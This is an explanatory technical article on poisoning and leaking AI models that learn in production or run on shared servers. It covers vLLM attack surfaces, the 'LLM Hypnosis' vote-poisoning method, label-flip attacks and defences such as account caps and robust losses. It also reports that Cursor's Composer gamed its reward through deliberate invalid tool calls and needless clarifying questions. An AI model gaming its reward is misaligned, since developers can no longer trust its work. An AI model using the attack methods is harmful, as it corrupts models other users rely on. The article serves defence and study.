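# Runtime poisoning and leakage of AI models: securing models that learn in production or run on shared servers

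## How a running model can be changed or copied

Runtime poisoning is a deliberate, harmful change to an AI model that is already in use. The attacker works through the data the model learns from, or alters its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) or other state that the server stores. Developers do most of their safety testing earlier, on a checkpoint, which is a complete saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. After poisoning, the model in use differs from the checkpoint that was approved. Runtime leakage is the disclosure of a deployed model's weights, or of the user data behind its updates, through the way an operator serves the model.

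### Training and serving

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. A language model combines those numbers with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a score for every token that could come next.

To set the weights, a training program runs the model on an example and measures the error, or loss, *L*. It then calculates how a small change in each weight *w* would affect the loss. To lower the loss, it replaces each *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint.

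Answering a request, which engineers call inference, runs the same calculation as training but doesn't adjust the weights. Hostile conversations therefore can't change a conventionally served model, however many there are. Online learning removes that protection because the operator updates the weights using data that arrives while the model is in use. The makers of the code editor Cursor, for example, do this with their users' reactions.

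A serving engine is the software that loads a model's weights onto processors and answers requests. Two widely used open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows vLLM's August 2025 code from start-up to finished answer. At start-up, the engine builds the network's structure on a graphics processor (GPU), copies in the weights from the checkpoint and switches the network to inference mode. It then measures the remaining memory and divides it into blocks for the KV cache. This cache stores "keys" and "values", intermediate results that the model computes for each token and needs again for every later one. Each block holds the keys and values for 16 tokens by default.

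When a request comes in, the engine tokenises the prompt and puts it in a queue. At each step, a scheduler picks which requests to run, and the engine combines them into one batch, so the same calculation processes text from different users. Masks restrict each request to its own tokens. One pass over the prompt fills the cache, and each further pass produces scores that the engine uses to pick one new token. This repeats until the engine reaches an end marker or a length limit. It then turns the tokens back into text, returns the answer and frees the memory blocks. If the model is too large for one GPU, the operator spreads the weights over several, sometimes in different machines, and parts of the calculation then travel over the internal network.

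### What outlives a request

**Base weights** stay in GPU memory from start-up until somebody replaces them or stops the server, and the checkpoint they came from usually stays on disk. Every request uses them, but ordinary requests don't change them. Only the operator's administrators and, with online learning, the training machines should be able to write to them. The training machines do this through weight synchronisation (sending new weights into running servers). But according to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, the engine's API key protects only some of the commands on its web server. It doesn't protect the command that updates the weights, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can call it. The guide recommends a proxy in front of the server that passes on only approved commands. Users see only the model's outputs, and reading the weights directly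 requires access to the checkpoint files or the serving process's memory.

**Adapters** are small sets of extra weights that an engine loads on top of a base model to change its behaviour. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) describes a 35 MB adapter file that turns a trusted model malicious. By comparison, a base model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. An operator who checks only the base model's file therefore learns little about what a server is running.

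Customers pick an adapter by name with each request. While the server runs, an administrator can replace an adapter's weights without changing its name, so customers' requests look the same before and after. This feature is meant for reinforcement learning. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* advises against loading adapters at runtime in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Runtime loading is off by default.

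**Normalisation statistics** matter mainly for image and sensor models. A batch-normalisation layer rescales internal signals using a running mean and variance gathered during training. Inference mode freezes both. If the operator leaves the layer in training mode, or lets it keep updating to adapt the model to new conditions, every batch of inputs shifts these statistics, so users change the model just by sending it data. Most large language models use other forms of normalisation, which compute any statistics afresh for each token without storing them.

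**Caches** are the state that most people can access. After a request ends, its keys and values stay in memory until the engine needs the space. Gordic explains that the engine labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. A later request that opens with the same text reuses the stored blocks instead of recomputing them. Every user writes to this prefix cache and can also read it indirectly, because a faster first token suggests that somebody has already sent the same opening. A leaked prompt is runtime leakage in the strict sense only if the operator also trains on it. Images and audio have a separate cache, in which a client may supply the label. vLLM's developers warn that if two clients use the same label for different pictures, both get results computed from whichever picture arrived first.

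The engine also keeps compiled code in a directory on disk and loads it without a cryptographic check. Loading some of the file formats can run arbitrary code, so anyone who can write to that directory may be able to take control of the engine. Only the account that runs the engine should have write access.

An operator that uses online learning must also guard the **log of conversations and reactions** held for the next update. Users add to this log by using the product, but only the operator's training jobs should be able to read it.

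### What the two terms leave out

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to a standard vocabulary. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning as one in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. It classifies model extraction as a privacy attack that obtains details of a model's architecture or parameters.

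These definitions fit online learning well. The real-world poisoning cases they list all involve systems that kept learning after release: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal's malware classifier. The definitions fit other cases poorly, because their glossary ties poisoning to the training stage and they leave attacks on hosting platforms to traditional cybersecurity. Neither field clearly covers a person who overwrites weights in a server's memory after training has ended, or who copies the checkpoint from its disk. Runtime poisoning and runtime leakage cover such a person too, because the terms are defined by when the harm occurs and what it does to the model, regardless of technique.

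Changing a running model differs from poisoning it before deployment. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase as poisoning. In the standard case, the victim trains on tainted data or downloads a tainted model, so the flaw is already in the checkpoint at release. A sufficiently good inspection of that file could in principle find the flaw, but it could not find a change that someone makes later in memory.

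In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads. This does not change the model's weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. A planted web page can repeat the attack on each visitor's assistant until someone removes the page. But if the operator trains on the hijacked conversation, the injection becomes a poisoned training example.

Drift occurs without an attacker, either because the world changes while the model's weights stay the same or because honest feedback changes the model in ways its developers did not intend. From the outside, it can look just like slow poisoning, which is one reason to record where each update came from.

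Software faults are the hardest to classify as accidents or attacks, since an attacker can trigger one on purpose. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, found by sending them many overlapping requests that were each valid on their own. Developers have confirmed ten, and seven of those ten corrupted state or broke the isolation between requests.

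To test one such bug, the researchers gave a model mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. The harmless request did not change the answers, but the triggering request caused the other user to receive fluent, well-formed and wrong answers, and the server reported no error. When the researchers swapped in three unrelated trigger texts, the corrupted answer stayed bit-for-bit identical. This rules out prompt injection and means that an attacker could spoil the victim's answer but not choose the wrong answer that replaced it. The bug is a fault when triggered by accident, but triggering it deliberately is a short-lived form of runtime poisoning, which acts on the cache and leaves the weights intact.

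### Three attackers

**A user with an account** can choose what to send and when, and can rate the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access. If the operator trains on ratings, the user also controls part of the training data. Zhao and colleagues assumed only such an account in their tests, with no malformed traffic, special privileges or code on the machine. Queries can also leak information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can't extract the model exactly but can build a substitute that performs similarly. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need an account. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let people use vLLM's API without the configured key until version 0.22.0 fixed it.

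**A tenant on the same hardware** is another customer who runs programs on the same machines. Containers or virtual machines separate the customers' software, but the customers may still share memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells rapidly and repeatedly, which can disturb the cells next to them. The attacker needs only an unprivileged process on the machine that holds the victim's model. Researchers have used Rowhammer to extract information about models, and it can also flip bits in stored weights.

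How much of a shared system a tenant can reach depends heavily on how the operator separates tenants. vLLM can use a framework named Ray to spread its work over many machines. vLLM's developers treat a whole Ray cluster as one zone of trust, in which anyone who can submit a job can run code on any machine. An operator who puts two customers in the same cluster therefore lets each run code on the other's servers.

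**An intruder running code on the server** with the serving process's permissions can directly read the checkpoint from disk, read or overwrite the weights in memory, and load an adapter. The intruder may also be able to reach other machines. Traffic between the machines of a vLLM deployment is unencrypted by default. When vLLM runs on Ray, it also copies most of the main process's settings to every worker by default, including any cloud-storage keys among them. An intruder who compromises one worker could then use those keys to open the store where the operator keeps all its checkpoints.

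Attackers can sometimes gain more access than they start with. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes an older vLLM configuration in which an attacker with only network access to an internal cache-transfer service could take control of the server. The table lists what each attacker can reach before gaining any further access.

| Attacker | State within reach | Possible change | Possible disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
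| User with an account | Shared caches; the feedback log, if the model learns online; normalisation statistics, if they keep updating | Wrong answers for other users; a gradual shift in later versions of the model | Hints of other users' prompts, from timing; a working imitation of the model, from its answers |
| Tenant running code on the same hardware | Memory chips that also hold the victim's weights; cache directories, if the operator shares them | Flipped bits in the weights; control of the engine, through a shared cache directory | Details of the model's architecture or weights, through side effects of the hardware |
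| Intruder with code on the server | Base weights, adapters, normalisation statistics and all caches; the feedback log, if the server can read it | Replacement of the whole model or of one adapter | A complete copy of the weights; users' conversations |

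## Deciding whose feedback may train the model

Online learning gives everyone who can leave feedback a small influence over the model's next weights. The operator has to decide which feedback becomes training data and how much each piece counts. Strict rules keep out some attackers, but they also discard honest feedback, and the model needs a lot of it to improve.

### Cursor's production loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its own users' work. In reinforcement learning (RL), software assigns each of the model's actions a number, called the reward. The training program then calculates the change to the weights that would make that action more likely and scales the change by the reward, so a negative reward makes the action less likely.

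One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor serves the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. Its software turns these into rewards, which the training program uses to update all the weights. The team then runs the updated model through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and deploys the checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor keeps the cycle short because the method works best on data from the model it is training, and older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

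Cursor trains Tab, its autocomplete model, with rewards based on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

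Cursor ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, comparing results from users given different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), so the loop may have changed.

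### Rewards that go wrong without an attacker

Composer learned to exploit its reward at least twice. It calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the team originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. This amounted to a reward of zero, which is better than a penalty. Suppose success earned +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, a real attempt would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and an invalid call would earn 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

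In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the code it changed, so asking a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The team noticed the falling edit rate in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Nobody attacked Cursor in either case, just as nobody attacked OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. The broken calls also show that if an admission rule drops feedback because of some feature of the model's answer, the model can learn to produce that feature whenever it expects a bad score. A rule based only on the account and the prompt doesn't have this weakness, because the user supplies both before the model answers.

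Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in production than in simulation, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. This is a fair point about honest users, but it doesn't apply to users who want the bad output.

### What a hostile voter can do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied such a user in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker has an ordinary account and controls the prompt and the vote but not the answer, so to plant a false claim, they must first get the model to state it. The prompt gives the model a true sentence and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the response when the model picks the false one. In a stronger version, the prompt also includes the question the attacker hopes other users will later ask.

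The random choice matters because the false answer has to be likely but not certain. If its probability *π* is near zero, the attacker almost never sees the false answer and has nothing to upvote. If *π* is near one, an upvote has almost no effect, because the answer can hardly become more probable. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the effect of an upvote is proportional to 1 − *π*, and the attacker can cast one in a fraction *π* of attempts. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), which peaks at *π* = 0.5. At *π* = 0.01 it is 4 per cent of that peak. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47 per cent and Zephyr-7B-beta 68 per cent.

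The researchers then trained on the votes, mostly with a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. It minimises the average of

1 − σ( *f* · *β* · [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and *f* the vote, +1 or −1. The term *r* is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference copy, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The term *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the model's own answers to that prompt, a measure of how far the model has moved overall. The constant *β*, 0.1 in these experiments, sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given change, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)) maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is lower when *r* is above *z*₀ for an upvoted answer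 or below *z*₀ for a downvoted one.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs pairs, a preferred answer *y*ᵥ and a rejected answer *y*ᵣ. It minimises the average of

−log σ( *β* · [ *r*(*x*, *y*ᵥ) − *r*(*x*, *y*ᵣ) ] )

This falls as the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one. Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true or who voted for it. Before the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so *r* is zero for every answer and a poisoned vote looks the same as an honest one.

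The standard training set had 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The main results are for Zephyr, with Qwen as a cross-check.

To find an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker privileged access and wrote false answers straight into the training set. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. These figures show that preference training can teach facts as well as style, but they don't measure what a user without privileged access can do.

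The effect was smaller when the attacker could only submit prompts and votes. The false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. In two-option questions, the model chose this claim 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent after it, or 65 per cent when the attacker's prompts included the target question. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the weaker attack mostly removed the model's preference for the correct answer, and the stronger one created a mild preference for the false one. The model's TinyMMLU score stayed around 60 per cent, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the attack.

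The attack had mixed results on open-ended questions, which are closer to real use. Asked what a wag is, the model kept its original answer even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. The false claim reached 16 per cent of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent in multiple choice, but open-ended answers changed only at very high doses of poisoned examples. Insecure code needed far less poisoning. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60 per cent of the model's open-ended solutions switched off the check that a program is talking to the genuine server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to change a fact it has learned. If so, coding assistants are more vulnerable to this attack than encyclopaedic chatbots.

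Under DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11 per cent in multiple choice, relative to the model before any fine-tuning, and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. This is much weaker than the effect under KTO, although they call the two comparable.

Both trained models have about seven billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, and nobody trained GPT-5 on the votes. The researchers also simulated the update, using a script to build the attacker's log and a public dataset in place of honest customers, and they applied no filter. The experiment makes the attack credible, but it doesn't show how many votes would shift a commercial model protected by working admission rules.

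### Which signals to accept

An attacker can cast a vote with one click. Faking an edit that stays in a codebase takes more work, because the attacker needs a project to keep it in. A script can do that too, so relying on behavioural signals makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An operator that ignores votes also loses feedback on things that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether an explanation was correct.

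The operator can also accept votes only on prompts it picks. For example, it might show raters two answers to a question sampled from ordinary traffic. The *LLM Hypnosis* method depends on the attacker controlling the prompt, which this restriction prevents. But the operator then learns nothing from votes on unusual requests that it didn't sample.

Discarding feedback makes the training signal noisier, by an amount that can be roughly estimated. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's training signal is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so discarding a quarter of them raises the error by about 15 per cent, and discarding half raises it by 41 per cent.

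### Capping and weighting accounts

A hypothetical batch contains 2,000 examples, 200 of them from one attacker. The other 1,800 come from honest users, with 900 casual users contributing one each and 90 heavy users contributing ten each. The table shows what happens when the operator limits how many examples each account may add.

| Cap per account | Honest examples kept | Share of an attacker with one account | Accounts needed for a 10% share |
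|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 0.55% | 20 |
| 5 | 1,350 | 0.37% | 30 |
| 1 | 990 | 0.10% | 110 |

A cap of ten discards no honest data, because no honest user exceeds it, and it cuts the attacker's share to about an eighteenth. Tightening it to five discards a quarter of the honest data and forces the attacker to open only ten more accounts. The tighter cap can even increase the attacker's share. An attacker with 40 accounts could still submit all 200 examples, which would now make up 12.9 per cent of a smaller batch. The best cap is just above what heavy honest users contribute. Beyond that, protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

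The cap must also apply across batches. In a five-hour loop, an account allowed ten examples per cycle can submit 48 a day and reach 200 in just over four days.

Whether to limit an attacker's share of the feedback or their total number of examples depends on how the operator trains the model. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share. When they diluted 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while honest feedback on other topics pushes it in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them. Souly, Rando and colleagues argue for the same pattern in poisoned training data more generally in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

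Batch size probably explains part of this. Hillel and colleagues' program averaged 33 examples per step. Adding honest data adds steps, but each poisoned example still makes up a thirty-third of the average in its step. If a program averaged the whole dataset in a single step, ten times as much data would cut each example's influence to a tenth. Operators that train in small batches should therefore set caps as absolute numbers over weeks or months. Large batches like Cursor's should dilute an attacker's examples better, but Hillel and colleagues report no mixture with less than one poisoned example in a hundred, and an attacker's share of a popular service's data could be far smaller.

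An operator can give less weight to feedback from some accounts. Suppose new accounts get a weight of 0.1. With a cap of ten examples per account, the attacker's 20 new accounts then contribute the equivalent of 20 examples instead of 200. But if a third of the honest examples also come from new accounts, the operator loses the equivalent of 540 of its 1,800 honest examples, or 30 per cent, and the model drifts towards the tastes of long-standing customers. An attacker can also get around the weighting by letting accounts age, or by buying or stealing old ones.

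A trust weight can also come from an account's voting record. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula that shows how. If *p* is the probability that the true preference matches the reported vote, and *w* is the vote's reliability, the probability of seeing that vote is

*w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · (1 − *p*)

A vote with weight *w* = 1 matches the true preference, one with *w* = 0 matches the opposite, and one with *w* = ½ carries no information. Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight, while Crowd-BT, an older method from 2013, assigns one weight to each annotator.

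The older choice has an advantage in catching saboteurs, because a single vote reveals very little about the rater. Let *d* be the strength of the true preference, defined so that honest raters favour the better answer with odds of *e*^*d* to one. Luo and colleagues prove that, if honest and reversed votes are equally common, even the best possible test of a single vote errs with probability 1/(1 + *e*^|*d*|). That is 50 per cent when neither answer is preferred (*d* = 0) and 12 per cent at *d* = 2. Several votes from one account reveal more. At *d* = 2, an honest rater votes against the better answer 12 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a rater who reverses every vote, so ten votes are usually enough to tell them apart.

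Even so, a rater's voting record does little to expose the *LLM Hypnosis* attacker. The attacker asks the model to pick one of two sentences at random. Either sentence satisfies that request, so an honest rater would have no preference between them, and the attacker can vote honestly on everything else. Judging raters by their records also penalises experts who rightly disagree with the majority. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for caps and trust weights rests on arithmetic rather than experiments.

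### Removing prompts that dictate the answer

In the *LLM Hypnosis* attack on facts, the prompt contains the false sentence word for word, so an operator can search for prompts that offer the model ready-made answers, or for answers that copy long passages from the prompt, and exclude those conversations from training.

Under this rule, a general chatbot would lose feedback on proofreading, quotation and summaries. A coding assistant would lose far more, because an edited file usually repeats most of the original. Checking the answer for copied text also brings back Cursor's broken-call problem, since a model could learn to quote the prompt to avoid a likely bad score. Searching only the prompt is safer. A milder rule would keep the conversation but exclude the copied words from training.

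Such a filter would probably miss some attacks. Hillel and colleagues used several wordings of the request, and mixing them made the attack slightly more effective in open-ended answers. In the coding attack, the prompt named only one unsafe setting and left the model to write the rest, so little of the answer was copied from the prompt. This attack also worked best on open-ended questions.

### Losses that tolerate false votes

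The remaining option is to accept doubtful feedback and train with a loss that limits its effect. Most research on this assumes label flips, in which someone reverses preferences in an existing dataset. An intruder in the feedback log or a group of hostile raters could do that.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses label flips in a simplified model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. Let *v* be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected answer, and let *z* be the number inside σ in the DPO loss. The gradient for this comparison is *β*(σ(*z*) − 1)*v*. Reversing the label changes it to *β*σ(*z*)*v*, so each flip adds *βv* to the gradient, whatever the current weights are. The attacker needs a set of flips whose additions cancel the honest data's gradient at the target model. If that gradient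 has length *G*, the attacker needs at least *G*/(2*β*) flips, because the features are scaled so that no *v* is longer than 2. With *β* = 0.1 and *G* = 100, that means at least 500 flips.

A defender can also use the length of *βv*, which shows how much damage a comparison could do if its label were false. The defender can calculate it before training, without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers, proposes Trim-K, which removes the *K* comparisons with the largest possible impact. The researchers tested it on 160,000 comparisons derived from Reddit, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. The table gives the distance (KL divergence) between each resulting model and a model trained on clean labels with standard DPO, so lower is better.

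| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest impact | Flips aimed at a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty for leaving the reference | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-corrected DPO is the best method against random mistakes and the worst against a targeted attack. It assumes that a known fraction *ε* of labels is wrong at random. If ℓ(*z*) is the ordinary loss and ℓ(−*z*) the loss with the label reversed, it uses

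[(1 − *ε*) · ℓ(*z*) − *ε* · ℓ(−*z*)] / (1 − 2*ε*)

When labels are flipped at random, the errors cancel on average, leaving the loss that clean labels would give. At *ε* = 0.3 the formula becomes 1.75 · ℓ(*z*) − 0.75 · ℓ(−*z*), which at the start of training pushes the model toward each label 2.5 times as hard as standard DPO does. This push never fades to zero, however well the model fits the label. If an attacker has chosen the flips to work together, the errors don't cancel, and the correction amplifies the attack.

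Trim-K does well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that it removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and only 42 per cent of them fell in the trimmed region, so Trim-K removed honest data and kept most of the flipped comparisons. WDPO, designed for data that differ from the population of interest, performed best against that attack, but its model ended up 0.096 away from the standard one even on clean data. When the researchers assumed 30 per cent flips and there were none, Trim-K discarded 48,000 good comparisons, and its model ended up 0.018 away from the standard one. A version that gives such comparisons less weight instead of discarding them ended up 0.007 away.

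Luo and colleagues start with an ordinary DPO fit, then weight each vote by how strongly the model contradicts it. Votes that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly keep their full weight. Votes that it contradicts more strongly count for less, and the method may eventually reverse them. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose, and it beat standard DPO trained on clean labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to the kind of comparison in which noisy labels were most common. It also reports better accuracy than earlier robust losses, both with random flips and with flips that favoured shorter answers.

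The guarantees for Luo and colleagues' method hold only if the first fit points in the right direction. If poisoned votes dominate that fit, the method may treat the honest votes as errors and reverse them. When a user is right and the model is confidently wrong, the user's vote looks just like sabotage, even though such corrections are among the most valuable feedback. The method returns a list of the votes it has down-weighted or reversed. An operator could have people review a sample of that list before training on the result, and accept the corrections that turn out to be right.

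## Limiting how far bad data can move the model

Some poisoned feedback will get past the admission rules and the reviewers, so the operator also needs to limit how far bad examples in the training data can move the weights.

Most of the theory concerns small models that learn from a stream of examples. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, made one of the first systematic studies. Their learner uses online gradient descent, which takes an ordinary training step after every example:

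*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*ₜ · [ ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) + ∇Ω(*w*ₜ) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *y*ₜ its label, ℓ the loss, and Ω a penalty that keeps the weights small. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity grows fastest, and *η*ₜ is the step size. An attacker who controls *x*ₜ or *y*ₜ controls part of the step. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the examples matters.

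### A running average under attack

The simplest case has a single weight *θ*, no penalty, and the loss ½(*x* − *θ*)². The rule then becomes a running average:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η*(*x* − *θ*)

Suppose honest inputs average 0 and an attacker supplies 2 per cent of the inputs, each equal to 10. The average input is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and *θ* settles around that value. If the operator clips the inputs so that anything above 3 counts as 3, *θ* settles around 0.06.

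This assumes that the bad inputs arrive evenly. Suppose instead that 50 arrive in a row, with *η* = 0.01. Each one moves *θ* 1 per cent of the remaining distance to 10, so *θ* reaches 10 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 3.95. The attacker has still supplied only 2 per cent of the inputs if the other 2,450 in that period are honest. It then takes about 300 honest inputs to bring *θ* back to 0.2.

| Setting | Steady shift with 2% bad inputs | Shift after 50 bad inputs in a row |
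|---|---|---|
| No defence, *η* = 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.95 |
| Inputs clipped at 3 | 0.06 | 1.18 |
| Step size cut to 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A smaller step helps only against bursts, and it makes the average ten times slower to follow an honest change. Clipping helps in both cases, but it can distort honest data because it limits rare valid inputs as well as planted ones. If 1 per cent of honest inputs are 20 and the rest average 0, the correct average is 0.2, but the clipped average is 0.03.

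Shuffling is a less demanding defence against bursts. If the operator collects 2,500 inputs before training and mixes up their order, the 50 bad ones are scattered among the honest ones, and *θ* stays near 0.2. Waiting to collect the inputs means training on older data, which Cursor's team tries to avoid. Capping each account's inputs also helps. An account limited to two of any 100 consecutive inputs can't push *θ* above about 0.31 on its own, however it times them.

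The operator can also pull *θ* back towards a fixed value *r*, taken from a version they trust. If this pull is as strong as the data's, *θ* settles halfway between *r* and the average input. With *r* = 0, the attacker's shift falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the model also learns only half of any legitimate change. *r* has to stay fixed, because if the operator resets it to the latest *θ* after every release, the shift grows from 0.1 to 0.15, then to 0.175, and eventually approaches 0.2.

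In a language model, an example with a large gradient is the counterpart of a large input. Training programs commonly clip the gradient of a whole batch, but one extreme example can still dominate the direction of the step. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging prevents this, but it takes more memory and computation. In a batch of 100, two bad examples can then contribute at most a fiftieth of the clipping limit to the average. Many training programs rescale the gradient again before they apply it, so the operator should also check the size of the final change to the weights.

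### How an attacker plans

Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can change up to *K* examples. An attacker who cares only about the finished model maximises the damage *f*(*w*_T) at the last step *T*, while one who wants to do harm throughout training maximises the sum of *f*(*w*ₜ) over all steps. The defence is to force every input into a bounded range, much like the clipping above.

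The researchers tested linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, including handwritten digits and spam. Attacks that exploited the order of the stream did more damage than attacks that ignored it. With a constant step size, the best way to spoil the finished model was to change examples near the end of the stream, where few honest examples remained to undo the damage. A predictable release schedule therefore helps an attacker who wants to spoil a particular version.

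Learners whose step size shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, probably because the first few examples largely determined their weights. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over the second half of the run, but they didn't test this.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker can see the future. They treat poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the branch of mathematics used to steer vehicles and chemical plants. The state is the learner's current weights *θ*ₜ together with the next honest example *z*ₜ. The attacker's action is to replace *z*ₜ with another example *a*ₜ, at a cost of

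*g* = *λ* · *g*_harm(*θ*ₜ) + *g*_change(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The first term is low when the model is close to what the attacker wants, and the second is low when the replacement resembles the original. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them. The attacker minimises the expected total of *g*, giving later steps less weight.

The attacker can do this without knowing the future by using the examples seen so far to guess what is coming and planning several steps ahead. The attacker carries out only the first step, then plans again. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the examples come from a finite set, the gap between this attacker and one who knows the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples observed. Keeping the training data's distribution secret therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker who can watch the stream.

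Few real attackers have this much access, so the results are best read as a worst case. An intruder in the training pipeline might be able to intercept every example and read the current weights, but a user with an account can't. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, found that results depend on which attacker is assumed. They derived conditions under which four standard defences allow or resist rapid poisoning by a powerful attacker. Against a weaker, more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was.

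### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

An operator might hope to catch poisoning by watching the model's accuracy. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, show why this can fail. In their analysis, a "teacher" supplies correct labels and a "student" learns from them. An attacker replaces each correct label *y* with

(1 − *a*) · *y* + *a* · *y**

where *y** is the label the attacker wants. With *a* = 0 the label stays correct, and with *a* = 1 the attacker replaces it completely. Changing labels costs the attacker something, in proportion to a constant *C*, and the strength of the attack is 1/*C*. For a linear student trained on very large batches, the best attack moves the student a fraction

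*d* = 1 / (*C* + 1)

of the way from the correct model to the attacker's model.

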